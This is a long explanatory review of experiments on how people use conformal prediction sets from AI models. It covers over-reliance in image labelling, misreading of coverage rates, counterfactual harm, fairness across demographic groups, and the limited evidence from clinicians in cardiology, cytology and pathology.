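At the end of the image-labelling experiment in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang and colleagues let participants describe how they had chosen their answers. Two researchers sorted the descriptions into categories. Each column below covers 150 people, and the percentages don't add up to 100 because some people described something else or nothing useful.

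| Described strategy | Single answer | Top-10 list | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked at the predictions first, then judged them | 17% | 32% | 39% |
| Formed an impression first, then checked the predictions | 23% | 20% | 23% |
| Consulted the predictions only when the image was too hard | 8% | 25% | 10% |
| Relied entirely on their own judgement | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Among people shown sets, more started with the predictions than with their own impression. This may contribute to over-reliance, because someone who reads the set first has no independent answer to compare it with. The experiment can't show whether it did, because people chose their own strategies, and those who found the images hard may have been more likely to start with the set.

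The model's top answer was nearly always wrong on the hard corrupted images, so a person who was shown only that answer and turned to it as a last resort would usually have picked a wrong label. Relying on predictions only for the hardest images would be prudent if the model tended to succeed where people fail.

Some people also said that they trusted the predictions. Of the 26 who trusted the conformal sets, half concentrated on the first suggestions. These sets were ordered from most to least probable, so people could infer some of the ranking that an unordered set lacks. Of the 35 who trusted the top-10 lists, 54% put more trust in predictions with high scores. About half of each group, then, didn't treat the options as equally likely. The Cresswell trial hid the order of its sets, so its participants couldn't have used it to judge which options were more likely.

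Hullman and colleagues describe another possible strategy, in which people extend the set to similar labels. Someone shown a set with two breeds of terrier might decide that the animal is a third breed. The set influenced this answer, but the answer would count in the adoption rate as rejecting the model's advice because it is outside the set.

The team also counted the people who chose every one of their answers from the display.

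| Images | Single answer | Top-10 list | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted (4 per person) | 39% | 95% | 90% |
| Corrupted (12 per person) | 3% | 25% | 48% |

People shown sets seemed much more sceptical of them when the images were corrupted, partly because they had three times as many chances to choose an answer outside the set. If everyone had the same chance of choosing from the display each time, these figures would imply adoption rates for conformal sets of about 97% on uncorrupted images and 94% on corrupted ones, compared with 99% and 89% for the top-10 lists. These estimates are rough, and because people differ, the true averages are probably lower.

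People shown top-10 lists chose labels outside them more often when the lists became less reliable, though perhaps not often enough. The lists contained the right label for about 98% of the uncorrupted images but only 70% of the corrupted ones, while coverage of the conformal sets shown stayed at 95%.

### Wrong answers with the right label on display

People often gave a wrong answer even though the right one was on the screen. Zhang and colleagues report that, for uncorrupted images, 60% of the wrong answers from people shown conformal sets came when the set contained the right label. For top-10 lists, the figure was 80%.

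Both figures seem too low. People shown prediction sets were wrong on about 27% of the uncorrupted images, and the sets lacked the right label for only 5%. Even if everyone got that 5% wrong, the sets would have included the right label for roughly four-fifths of the errors. The same calculation gives at least nine-tenths for the top-10 lists. Whichever figures are right, in most errors on uncorrupted images people were shown the right label and didn't pick it, so higher coverage could have prevented only a minority of these errors.

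Not all of these errors are over-reliance. People relied on the set too much if they would have recognised the right breed of dog on their own but settled for another breed near the top of the set. Others had no idea with or without the set and guessed wrong. Researchers could separate the two by asking for an answer before showing the set and again afterwards.

Sticking with the displayed labels can also be reasonable if searching takes effort. Participants spent about 20 minutes on 16 images and earned 25 cents for each correct label. If searching the other labels raised their chance of being right by five percentage points, it would add an average of 1.25 cents to their earnings. Hullman and colleagues discuss theories of attention in which a person weighs the value of more information against the effort of getting it. In these theories, a set helps by narrowing the search without extra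 effort. A participant who stops at a plausible label may be using their time sensibly, but the same habit would be dangerous in a clinic, where an error does far more harm than the loss of 25 cents.

The clearest evidence of over-reliance is that, on the hard corrupted images with the longest sets, people with top-10 lists did much worse than people who saw no predictions. Many of them must have given up a correct answer, or never reached one they would have found without the list. Zhang and colleagues found that, of the people shown predictions, only those with conformal sets reliably did at least as well as people shown none. But these sets had unusually good coverage for corrupted images. No one has tested whether people would reject conformal sets that were wrong as often as the top-10 lists were.

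### What people would pay

At the end, participants stated how much they would pay, from $0 to $8, to have the same display for another 16 images. These amounts can be compared with how much each display raised the average bonus.

| Display | Average stated price | Average gain in bonus | Excess of price over gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | $1.70 | $0.86 | $0.84 |
| Top-10 list | $1.84 | $0.88 | $0.96 |
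| Conformal set | $1.78 | $0.98 | $0.80 |

People offered about twice the help's cash value, whichever display they had used. The 98-cent gain from conformal sets corresponds to about four more correct labels out of 16. The differences between displays are well within the margins of error, so there is little sign that people overvalued sets more than the other displays, or noticed that sets had helped slightly more.

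Zhang and colleagues consider the measure imperfect, partly because participants couldn't see how well they would have done without help. The question was also hypothetical, and people may have been willing to pay for an easier task as well as a larger bonus. Still, the result contrasts with the early experiment by Babbar and colleagues, in which people trusted sets more than single answers and found them more useful. That experiment showed single answers without confidence scores, which may explain part of the difference.

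### What people may think 95% means

The "95%" beside a set is an average across cases, but people will probably read it as the chance that this particular set contains the right answer. Sets can reach 90% coverage by covering only the easy cases (*Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, 2025).

The mistake can change a decision. The two skin patients from the beginning both had sets labeled "90%", but the first patient's set had a 95% chance of containing the right diagnosis and the second's had an 85% chance. Suppose a doctor orders another test whenever the chance that the set omits the right diagnosis is above 12%. Taking the label literally, the doctor would put that chance at 10% for both patients and test neither. The second patient's chance is 15%, so that patient should have had the test.

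The harm this does depends on how much coverage varies between sets. On the 25,000 ordinary images that Zhang and colleagues used to check their sets, coverage was 96% for sets with at most one label, 95% for sets of 2 to 15 labels, and 97% to 98% for the larger sizes they list, so applying the stated 95% to a set of any of these sizes would have been nearly right. But in the Arabic medical questions, one-item sets contained the right answer only 78% of the time, against a target of 90%.

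The average coverage rate is a reasonable starting point when a person knows nothing about a case. They make a mistake if they keep relying on it when the size of the set, the type of patient or their own knowledge suggests a different rate.

The closest evidence that people make this mistake comes from studies of confidence intervals. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The 95% describes the method, but people often apply it to the one interval in front of them. Hullman and colleagues cite studies by Belia and colleagues (2005) and Hoekstra and colleagues (2014), which found that even researchers misinterpret these intervals. They also cite medical papers that make the same mistake by describing ordinary conformal prediction as a personalised measure of uncertainty.

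The comparison with confidence intervals has limits. A confidence interval usually concerns one fixed quantity, such as the average effect of a drug, and a reader may never learn whether the interval was right. A doctor who uses prediction sets sees hundreds of them and may eventually learn many of the diagnoses. The doctor could then correct a misunderstanding of the sets, or at least notice that some kinds fail more often. People who are told the coverage once and never see the results couldn't learn this way.

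The wording on the screen may also encourage the mistake. In the GoEmotions task, Cresswell and colleagues introduced every set with the words "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of". The most natural reading is that the 92% applies to the particular comment being shown. Even sets with only one emotion had this label, which made them look just like a single answer with a confidence score of 0.92.

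People might also wrongly think that each member of a set has a 92% chance of being right, or that an answer outside the set is impossible. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was unclear whether people misinterpret the coverage rate or disregard labels outside the set. No experiment appears to have tested this directly since then. We can't tell from the adoption rates, because a person may choose from a set without believing that the answer must be in it.

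Researchers could test for misreading fairly simply by showing people sets of different lengths, all labelled "95%", and asking how many out of 100 such sets contain the right answer. One group could see the current wording, and another a sentence such as "For about 95 of every 100 patients, the list contains the right diagnosis". Hullman and colleagues cite earlier work on other displays of uncertainty, which suggests that people make better decisions when they see probabilities as counts. The researchers would also need to include some sets without the right answer and record who chose an answer outside them. If the new wording corrected people's estimates but they kept choosing from the same sets, the misreading would matter much less than it seems.

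## Who can be made worse off by a prediction set?

Most results so far are averages, which can improve even when some people are made worse off. A patient is worse off if the doctor would have made the right diagnosis alone but makes a wrong one with the set. A group of patients can also fall behind if the sets mainly improve decisions about everyone else.

### Right alone, wrong with the set

In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and colleagues compare two answers by the same person about the same case: the one they give alone and the one they would have given with the set. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the counterfactual harm in that case is

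max(0, score alone − score with the set)

The harm rate is the share of all cases in which the prediction set turns a right answer into a wrong one. The total includes cases the person would have got wrong without the set.

Here are ten invented patients whose doctor must choose from the set.

| Patient | Right diagnosis in the set? | Doctor alone | Doctor with the set | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
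| 1 to 6 | Yes | Right | Right | None |
| 7 | No | Right | Wrong | Harmed |
| 8 and 9 | Yes | Wrong | Right | Helped |
| 10 | No | Wrong | Wrong | None |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, and the harm rate is 10%. A trial that compared only average accuracy would show the same ten-point gain if the sets had helped one patient and harmed none.

Nobody can observe the last column directly, because a doctor who has seen the set can't answer the same case as if they hadn't. A trial with separate groups can only give a minimum for the harm rate, which must be at least as large as any fall in accuracy. In the image-labelling trial by Zhang and colleagues, top-10 lists lowered accuracy on one group of hard images from 52% to 30%, so the harm rate there was at least 22%. When accuracy rises, the minimum is zero, so it doesn't show whether any harm occurred.

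Straitouri and colleagues can estimate harm because they assume strict use and counterfactual monotonicity. The second assumption, which can't be tested, is that anyone who finds the right answer in a long list would also find it in a shorter one that contains it. Harm can then occur only when the set lacks the right answer, so the clinic counts the cases where the doctor was right alone and the set would have left out the right diagnosis. Patient 7 is the only such case, so the estimate is 10%. The count uses only the doctor's unaided answers, which means the clinic can make it before showing anyone a set. Under the same assumptions, the harm rate can't exceed the share of sets that leave out the right answer, which is at most about 5% with 95% coverage.

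The weaker, testable version of the assumption implies only that, on the eight patients whose sets contain the right diagnosis, the doctor does at least as well on average with the sets as alone. The doctor alone was wrong about two of these patients, and so would be wrong about at most two with the sets. But those two could be patients the doctor would have diagnosed correctly alone. Patient 7 is harmed in either case, so the harm rate is between 10% (one patient) and 30% (three patients).

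The upper limit of this range can be almost meaningless. If the set contains every possible answer, the person is in effect working alone and nobody is harmed, but the formula still gives an upper limit equal to the share of cases people get wrong alone. That share was 23% on the noisiest photographs the team used, and with one classifier the upper limit stayed at about 23% however large the sets were.

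### Keeping harm under a limit

To control the harm rate, a designer chooses a limit and collects past cases with both the true answer and the person's own answer. The designer then lengthens the sets until

(number of harmed cases + 1) / (number of cases + 1) ≤ limit

With 99 past cases and a 5% limit on harm, the sets may leave out the right answer in at most four of the cases the person got right alone. With a 1% limit, they may not leave it out in any of those cases. If the new case comes from the same pool as the old ones and the stronger assumption holds, the expected harm in the new case is within the limit. Longer sets also meet the limit, so the designer can pick whichever permitted length gives the best accuracy.

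Straitouri and colleagues tested this on two collections of answers about noisy photographs in 16 categories. One has 32,431 answers from 145 people working alone, so the team had to simulate how accurate those people would be with sets. The other contains real answers from the trial of strict and lenient use. In both, every setting except showing all 16 labels caused some harm.

Limiting harm to 1% also reduced accuracy on the noisiest photographs, where the most accurate settings exceeded that limit. The team shows this loss in graphs but doesn't give a single figure for it. On clearer photographs the loss was minimal. Some of the loss arose because the team calibrated on only a tenth of the images, which made the method cautious. With more calibration images, the method more often permitted settings with harm close to 1%, and these did best on accuracy.

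Like accuracy, the limit weights all errors equally. It is also an average, so the harm could fall mostly on one demographic group, as Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge.

A more basic objection is that counterfactual harm can be a poor guide when there are several options. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) uses an example about tuberculosis treatment to show that comparing options two at a time can produce a cycle. Suppose there are three displays, A, B and C, and three equally common kinds of patient. The first kind does best with A, then B, then C; the second with B, then C, then A; and the third with C, then A, then B. Switching from A to B leaves two-thirds of patients worse off, and so does switching from B to C or from C back to A. This cycle needs at least three grades of outcome, so it can't arise when answers are only right or wrong, but it could with real treatments. The paper's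 alternative, interventionist harm, avoids the cycle and doesn't depend on what would have happened to the same patient under two different options.

### Letting the person answer first

Another way to protect a person's correct answers is to ask for them before the model contributes anything. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, have the person propose a list, which the model then prunes or extends. The system has two guarantees:

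- **Low counterfactual harm:** if the person's list contains the right answer, the final list drops it at most a chosen share of the time. In symbols, P(Y ∉ C | Y ∈ H) ≤ ε, where Y is the right answer, H the person's list and C the final one.
- **Complementarity:** if the person's list lacks the right answer, the final list adds it at least a chosen share of the time, or P(Y ∈ C | Y ∉ H) ≥ 1 − δ.

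"Harm" and "complementarity" have narrower meanings here than elsewhere, because both guarantees cover only which answers are on the list. A person can still pick a wrong answer when the right one is on it.

The model uses one probability threshold for answers the person proposed and another for answers they didn't. Suppose a doctor proposes eczema and psoriasis, and the model gives eczema a probability of 0.50, ringworm 0.35, melanoma 0.12 and psoriasis 0.03. If proposed answers need at least 0.05 to be kept and new ones need at least 0.30 to be added, the final list is eczema and ringworm. Noorani and colleagues prove that, with the true probabilities, this kind of rule gives the shortest lists on average that satisfy both guarantees. In practice, they split past cases by whether the person's list contained the right answer and calibrate one threshold on each group.

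In one test, the people's lists contained the right label for 80% of very noisy photographs. With 5% harm and 70% recovery, the expected coverage was 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.90, which matched the observed coverage. The paper's results table labels the 70% as δ, but the coverage figures fit only if it is 1 − δ. The final lists were shorter, averaging 1.49 labels instead of 2. The model's own lists averaged 1.65 labels at about the same coverage.

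No one used this system live. For the photographs, the team built each "human" list from the labels that earlier participants had chosen most often. For medical diagnosis, the patients were synthetic and the lists came from a rule-based diagnostic program. For crime rates, the team simulated people's estimates by adding random noise to the true figures. These tests show that the method can combine two sources of information into better lists, but they don't show that anyone makes better decisions with the lists.

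The guarantees also assume that people keep proposing lists in the same way. A doctor who knows that the model will add missing answers might start proposing shorter lists. A second version of the method therefore adjusts the thresholds after every case. If the model drops a correct answer, for example, it becomes less likely to drop an answer in the next case.

*Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) extends this to conversations in which both sides can revise their lists several times. Users decide what counts as harm, for example dropping an answer they proposed in the latest round, or in any round. The guarantee limits failures as a share of all problems and holds however people behave, but only over a long run. With an adjustment step of 0.1, the failure rate could exceed the target by 11 percentage points over 100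 problems, and by about one point over 1,000.

In the first experiment, a language model played the human in a diagnosis task. The second used 50 people recruited through Prolific, who completed 20 trials each. In each trial, they saw a cluttered picture for one second and guessed how many of a certain shape it contained, giving a range of three consecutive numbers. An AI assistant then showed its own set, and participants saw the picture for another half second before revising their range. The assistant then showed its final set, and participants gave a final answer.

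The team randomly assigned participants to three versions of the assistant. People more often abandoned a range containing the right count when the harm target was 30% than when it was 5%. They more often recovered from a wrong start when the assistant had the stricter complementarity target. This is good evidence that the contents of the model's set affect people's final answers, although each version had only about 17 participants.

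The most striking numbers are less conclusive. In one version, people whose initial range included the right count dropped it 5.1% of the time when the assistant's set included it and 35.3% of the time when the set didn't. But the assistant probably made its mistakes on harder pictures, where people were also less sure of themselves, so the sets may not explain the whole difference. No group took the second look without an assistant, so the study can't separate the assistant's effect on recovery from the effect of seeing the picture again.

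### Unequal gains between groups

In the first trial by Cresswell and colleagues, people shown sets tended to do worse than unaided people on the kinds of object the model recognised poorly. A similar pattern across groups of people would raise a question of fairness, which the 600-person follow-up, *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tests. Cresswell and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and assigned 50 participants to each combination of three tasks and four conditions. Each participant judged 50 cases after 20 practice cases.

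The groups are made up of the people being judged, not the participants. For the photographs, which had 20 possible occupations, the team compared four age groups, one of them "unknown". For the biographies (ten possible occupations) and the recordings (eight possible emotions), the team compared women with men.

One condition used standard conformal sets, calibrated on everyone together. Another used sets with equalised coverage, calibrated separately for each group so that every group gets about 90% coverage. The table shows how each changed the odds of a correct answer compared with no help.

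| Task | Group being judged | Standard sets | Equal-coverage sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Younger | +34% | +37% |
| Photographs | Middle | +20% | +19% |
| Photographs | Older | +8% | −9% |
| Photographs | Unknown age | +6% | −9% |
| Biographies | Women | +46% | +91% |
| Biographies | Men | +63% | +44% |
| Recordings | Women | +34% | +43% |
| Recordings | Men | +36% | +12% |

If participants were right 60% of the time without help, equal-coverage sets would raise their accuracy to about 67% for photographs of younger people and lower it to about 58% for photographs of older people. The apparent harm to the older and unknown groups was not statistically significant, and the test photographs included only 91 older people.

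The next table compares the gaps between groups. A ratio of 1.51 means the change in odds was 51% more favourable for the most helped group than for the least helped.

| Task | Kind of set | Largest gap in coverage (points) | Largest gap in average set size (labels) | Ratio between most and least helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Average-k | 5.8 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Photographs | Standard | 11.4 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
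| Photographs | Equal coverage | 2.6 | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Biographies | Average-k | 3.3 | 0.01 | 1.34 |
| Biographies | Standard | 2.7 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| Biographies | Equal coverage | 0.0 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| Recordings | Average-k | 2.8 | 0.12 | 1.02 |
| Recordings | Standard | 3.9 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| Recordings | Equal coverage | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.28 |

On all three tasks, gains were more unequal with equal-coverage sets than with standard ones. The ratios are only descriptive, and since they can't fall below 1, chance alone pushes them up. If equalising coverage had no effect, gains would still be more unequal with equal-coverage sets on all three tasks about one time in eight. The pattern is weak evidence by itself, but the team predicted it in advance and had a reason to expect it.

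### Why equal coverage can widen the gap

When a model is less accurate on one group than another, standard sets with a 90% coverage target tend to cover the easy group more than 90% of the time and the hard group less. To equalise coverage, the designer has to lengthen the hard group's sets and can shorten the easy group's. People usually make better decisions with short sets, so equalising coverage helps the easy group and makes the hard group worse off.

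The accuracy formula given at the start, c × s + (1 − c) × r, shows how a prediction set can make someone worse off. In this invented example, r is 0.2 throughout.

| Group | Sets | Coverage (c) | Right when the set contains the answer (s) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Standard | 94% | 90% | 85.8% |
| Easy | Equal coverage | 90% | 95% | 87.5% |
| Hard | Standard | 86% | 75% | 67.3% |
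| Hard | Equal coverage | 90% | 69% | 64.1% |

The hard group's sets now contain the right answer more often, but people find it less often among the extra labels. The gap in accuracy grows from 18.5 percentage points to 23.4.

Cresswell and colleagues conclude that designers should equalise either the average set size or the share of one-item sets across groups. Across their nine combinations of task and method, both measures were more closely related to unequal gains than coverage was.

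The evidence on set size is more mixed than this recommendation suggests. On the biographies, average-k sets were nearly identical in size for women and men, yet gains were as unequal as with equal-coverage sets. On the photographs, average-k sets had a larger size gap than standard sets but more equal gains. Set size is probably part of the explanation, but which wrong answers are in the set may also matter. No condition in the trial was designed to equalise set size, so the proposed remedy is untested in people.

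In *Beyond Procedure*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested more methods, using language models in place of participants. On all four tasks, methods with smaller coverage gaps tended to have more unequal gains, and methods with smaller size gaps had more equal ones. The method they favour calibrates similarly difficult labels together instead of grouping people, so it doesn't use anyone's age, gender or race. It gave fairly equal gains and a useful improvement in accuracy.

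The language models are a rough substitute for people. On the three tasks from the human trial, their gains, like people's, were more unequal with equal-coverage sets than with standard ones, but the amounts differed greatly from people's. With equal-coverage sets, the most helped group's advantage on the recordings was 28% for people and 79% for the language model. On the biographies, it was 33% for people and 8% for the model. Liu and colleagues describe the method as a cheap first check to guide human trials.

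### The case for equal coverage

Yaniv Romano and colleagues proposed equalised coverage in *With Malice Towards None* (2019). They argued that a model's predictions should not appear more certain than they are for anyone. If a screen shows "90%", that figure should be true for older patients as well as younger ones. When predictions are less certain for one group, that group's sets should be longer, and the difference should prompt the designers to collect more data on it. The paper describes equal coverage together with equal length as a landmark of truly fair treatment, so it did not treat unequal lengths as harmless.

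The trials don't refute this argument. With standard sets, coverage on the photographs differed by up to 11 percentage points between age groups, so the stated 90% was misleading for some groups. Equalising set size would not correct that and could make it worse, because the easiest way to shorten a hard group's sets is to let them miss the right answer more often.

How much set length matters depends on who uses the sets. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme cases. An expert verifier recognises the right answer whenever it is in the set, so their accuracy equals the coverage, whatever the set's length. A random guesser picks any member of the set, so at the same coverage they are less accurate with longer sets. If coverage were equal across groups, expert verifiers would be equally accurate for every group. The trial participants were laypeople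 and evidently far from perfect verifiers, so the tr
ials' result might not carry over to specialists who can quickly dismiss wrong answers.

Requiring people to choose a label from the set also strengthens the case for equal coverage. Accuracy then can't exceed coverage, so a group with low coverage would have many wrong answers however short its sets were. Participants in these trials could choose any label, so the trials provide little evidence about this.

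The measure of fairness is also open to question, because Cresswell and colleagues compare how much each group gains rather than how accurate decisions about each group end up. Suppose people are right 80% of the time about one group and 50% about another, and sets raise both to 90%. The gains are very unequal, but the gap in accuracy has closed, and most people would call that fairer. This objection has little force for the photographs, because the largest gains went to younger people, the group for which the model was already most accurate, while the hardest groups gained least or lost. For the biographies, the unequal gains alone don't show whether the gap in accuracy grew or shrank.

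The trials show that equal coverage across groups is not enough to make decisions fair, and they suggest that it can make decisions less fair when laypeople are free to ignore the sets. They don't refute the argument that stated coverage should be accurate for each group. A designer could address both concerns by keeping the standard sets and stating each group's actual coverage beside them, say 94% for one and 83% for another. Nobody seems to have tested whether people would use that information well.

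Other researchers have proposed different fairness standards. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) proposes equal coverage among people with the same true outcome, which generally conflicts with equal coverage for whole groups. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) cites the human trials as a reason to look for alternatives, and judges fairness for each individual by whether their set would have been different if their gender or race had been different. Both standards still apply to the sets rather than the decisions made with them, and sets that meet them could lead to unequal decisions for the same reason that sets with equal coverage did.

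Any standard based on group averages also depends on how the groups are made up. *Tilted Mondrian* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that equal coverage for women and men can hide large gaps within particular occupations, and that the group with larger sets on average can have smaller sets within each occupation. Suppose women's sets average 1.2 labels in an easy occupation and 2.8 in a hard one, while men's average 1.4 and 3.0. If 80% of the women and 20% of the men are in the hard occupation, women's sets average 2.5 labels overall and men's 1.7. A designer who equalised the overall averages would shorten women's sets further, although they were already shorter than men's in each occupation.

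## Is there evidence from doctors and other trained experts?

Most participants in these experiments were volunteers recruited online, and most of the tasks needed no professional training. There is much less evidence from doctors. As of late 2026, no published trial appears to have compared clinicians' decisions with and without sets from a working conformal model. The closest study involved cardiologists, but it used simulated advice.

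### Cardiologists with simulated advice

Famiglini and colleagues asked 62 cardiologists to interpret electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. One group saw a single suggested diagnosis for each ECG, and the other saw a set of possible diagnoses. The researchers simulated the system's advice (a "Wizard of Oz" study), so the study tests the effect of presenting advice as a set, but not how often a real model's sets would miss the right diagnosis or how many diagnoses they would contain.

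Cardiologists shown sets were more accurate, particularly on complex cases (Cohen's d of 0.53) and among those with less than ten years' experience (0.67). These effects are about as large as the advantage of conformal sets over top-3 lists in the Cresswell trial. If the groups were equal in size and the team compared one average per cardiologist, the margin of error on the 0.53 is about ±0.5, so the true benefit could be very small or very large. Both groups received advice, so the comparison doesn't show how much either kind improved accuracy over unaided reading.

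Some participants also saw written explanations, which improved accuracy by a similar amount (0.62). Carreiro (2024), in *Research and Innovation in Healthcare*, describes the same experiment and adds that human experts wrote the explanations and that the explanations helped only on complex cases.

*The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, an older experiment by Novotny, Bond and colleagues, tested fixed-length lists. Thirty junior doctors, half of them training in cardiology, interpreted the same 100 ECGs three times, with four weeks between rounds. In one round they had no suggestions. In another they saw one suggested diagnosis, which was deliberately wrong half the time. In the last, which was strict use with 100% coverage, they had to choose from four suggestions, exactly one of which was right.

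Wrong single suggestions often misled the doctors. Cardiology trainees accepted 31% of them and the other doctors 42%, a difference that could be due to chance. Overall accuracy was highest with four suggestions, but the design favoured that round because it always came last and turned a written diagnosis into a multiple-choice question. The odds of a correct reading were about 2.5 times higher with one correct suggestion than with four suggestions. A doctor who is right 80% of the time with four suggestions would be right about 91% of the time with a correct single suggestion, so a more accurate machine could easily have reversed the result.

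### Ruling a condition out or in

Doctors don't always want to pick one label. For *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (2021), Lu, Lemay and colleagues interviewed four clinicians with 5 to 20 years' experience of medical imaging: a neuroradiologist, a radiologist, a neurologist and a clinical fellow. The researchers identified two uses for prediction sets from the clinicians' accounts of their work.

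- **Ruling out:** A patient with a suspected stroke has a scan to check for bleeding in the brain. The usual treatment for a blocked vessel is a clot-dissolving drug, which would make a bleed worse, so the doctor must exclude a bleed first.
- **Ruling in:** An emergency department has few beds and wants to send healthy patients home quickly. It needs to identify the patients who may have a critical condition and keep them for treatment.

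In the labelling trials, each extra wrong label gave people another way to make a mistake. But a doctor who wants to rule out a bleed only needs to know whether "bleed" is in the set. A set of eight conditions that doesn't include a bleed would answer that question, while a set of two that does include one would not. In triage, a set of three critical conditions might be enough reason to keep a patient before anyone has to choose among them.

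Ordinary coverage is poorly suited to both uses because it averages over diagnoses. In the skin photographs that Lu and colleagues used, about 137 in every 1,000 showed a malignant condition. Sets could leave out the correct diagnosis for 100 of those 137 and still have 90% coverage. *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences* (Vazquez and Facelli, 2022) describes *Mondrian* conformal prediction, which can calibrate each diagnosis separately but needs enough past cases of each.

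Dangerous conditions are often rare, so it is difficult to show that a system seldom misses them. To show with 95% confidence that a system misses at most 1% of severe cases, a hospital would need 299 severe cases with no misses. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tested a conformal method that limits severe errors in three kinds of medical imaging. The method could support a 5% limit in two of them, but a 1% limit in none. After the correction for making several claims at once, there were too few severe cases to certify a 1% limit even if the method had made no errors.

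Lu and colleagues also tried both uses on a collection of photographs covering 114 skin conditions, 11 of them malignant, without any clinicians taking part. With a 90% target, sets for malignant cases contained the right condition roughly 85% to 100% of the time, depending on skin type and method. The sets did badly at ruling out malignancy, because at most about one in five non-malignant cases had a set free of all 11 malignant conditions. This is hard to avoid with long sets, since even 15 conditions drawn at random would include a malignant one about 80% of the time. The test also didn't measure how often patients whose sets contain no cancer have cancer anyway, which is what a doctor would most want to know.

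Lu and colleagues proposed prediction sets as an answer to needs that clinicians had described in interviews, but the interviews don't show that clinicians want the sets. The radiologist asked for plain categories such as "highly confident" or "uncertain", and said, "Don't overwhelm the radiologist with 83% or 87%." Two of the four interviewees suggested hiding low-confidence predictions in some situations, but a conformal method shows a longer set when confidence is low.

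### Sets compared with experts' own labels

A clinician may reasonably read a set as a list of plausible diagnoses. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (Hagos, Suutala and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the labels in a set are ones that experts would give. The team used Pap smears (samples of cervical cells) from 294 women at a hospital in rural Kenya. An AI model picked out small image tiles, and cytology experts with at least 16 years' experience labelled them. The team sorted the labels into four classes: negative, low-grade abnormality, high-grade abnormality and artefact (something other than a usable cell image).

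In the test, four experts each labelled the same 438 tiles from 25 slides. They often disagreed, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.32 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). For each tile, the team compared the conformal set with all the labels the experts had given. The table shows the results for one of three neural networks, with a 95% coverage target.

| Method | Set contains the majority label | Average set size | Labels in the set that no expert gave | Experts' labels missing from the set | Exact match |
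|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple score | 92% | 1.69 | 20% | 30% | 34% |
| APS | 96% | 2.08 | 28% | 24% | 29% |
| RAPS | 98% | 2.21 | 31% | 22% | 27% |

The method with the best coverage also added the most labels that no expert had given. Changing the error rate didn't solve the problem, because shorter sets left out more of the experts' labels. Across all the networks, methods and error rates, about a third of the sets matched the experts' labels exactly. The simple score reached only 68% to 71% coverage when the target was 80%.

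An exact match is a demanding standard, and conformal prediction doesn't guarantee it. Each expert could give only one label per tile, so any others they considered and rejected weren't recorded. If each expert had a 15% chance of choosing a particular label, all four would leave it out about half the time. Some of the "extra" labels may therefore have been reasonable. The experts' majority label could also be wrong, since the comparison used no biopsy results.

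A prediction set may include a label such as "high-grade" only because the method couldn't exclude it at the chosen error rate, so a clinician shouldn't assume the model has found evidence for every label in the set. Hagos and colleagues warn that seeing the right label in a set may lead people to take the others seriously too. They didn't test this, because no clinician in their study made decisions with the sets.

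The team also reports that set size reflected disagreement among the experts well, with up to 93% agreement between the size of the set and the number of different labels the experts gave. The 93% figure is for the APS sets in the table and is hard to reconcile with their 29% exact match rate. A set of the right size that contains the majority label would match about a third of the time even if its other labels were random, and it would always match when the experts were unanimous. The 93% may compare overall totals instead of individual tiles.

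Small sets could be misleading on unfamiliar images. When the team gave the networks images of bone marrow cells, which belong to none of the four classes, only one of the three networks produced larger sets. Clinicians therefore couldn't rely on set size to identify unsuitable images.

### What medical studies measure instead

In a 2021 search, Vazquez and Facelli found 14 papers on clinical uses of conformal prediction, and most of the research had no input from practising clinicians. Later studies have better data, but they still tend to evaluate only the sets and assume that people will use them well.

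In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) trained a system on 7,788 prostate biopsies. On 794 new biopsies from the same laboratory, the system made 14 errors in telling cancer from benign tissue without conformal prediction. With conformal prediction at a 99.9% target, it made one error but flagged 175 biopsies (22%) for a person to review.

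With only two options, a set that contains both shows only that the model could not rule out either one, so showing it to a pathologist is equivalent to flagging the biopsy for review. The model made only 14 errors in total, so its first choice was right for more than nine in ten of the flagged biopsies. Whether 175 reviews are worth about 13 avoided errors depends on the pathologists' time and accuracy, neither of which the study measured. Olsson and colleagues estimated how well the system and a pathologist would do together, but they assumed the pathologist would have expert-level accuracy on the flagged cases.

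On 179 biopsies with unusual tissue, errors fell from 44 to 3, but the system flagged 80% of the cases, which is sensibly cautious but leaves most of the work to the pathologist. The team also found that 10 to 49 biopsies were enough to detect that a new scanner or laboratory had made the predictions less reliable. A hospital could use this check even if its doctors never saw a prediction set.

The prostate sets seem to reflect experts' disagreement better than the cervical ones. For 87 biopsies that 23 specialists graded for severity, sets with an 80% target contained 83% of the specialists' individual votes. This measure doesn't penalise extra grades, so a set of all five would contain every vote, but the sets with more than one grade typically had only two.

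Yaseen, Hippe and colleagues (2026), in *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, built a prototype that predicts whether advanced lung cancer will respond to treatment. Of the 27 patients with usable outcomes, 18 responded. Their best pre-treatment model had an AUROC of 0.85, meaning it would rank a random responder above a random non-responder 85% of the time. It gave a single label to 89% of patients and both labels to the rest.

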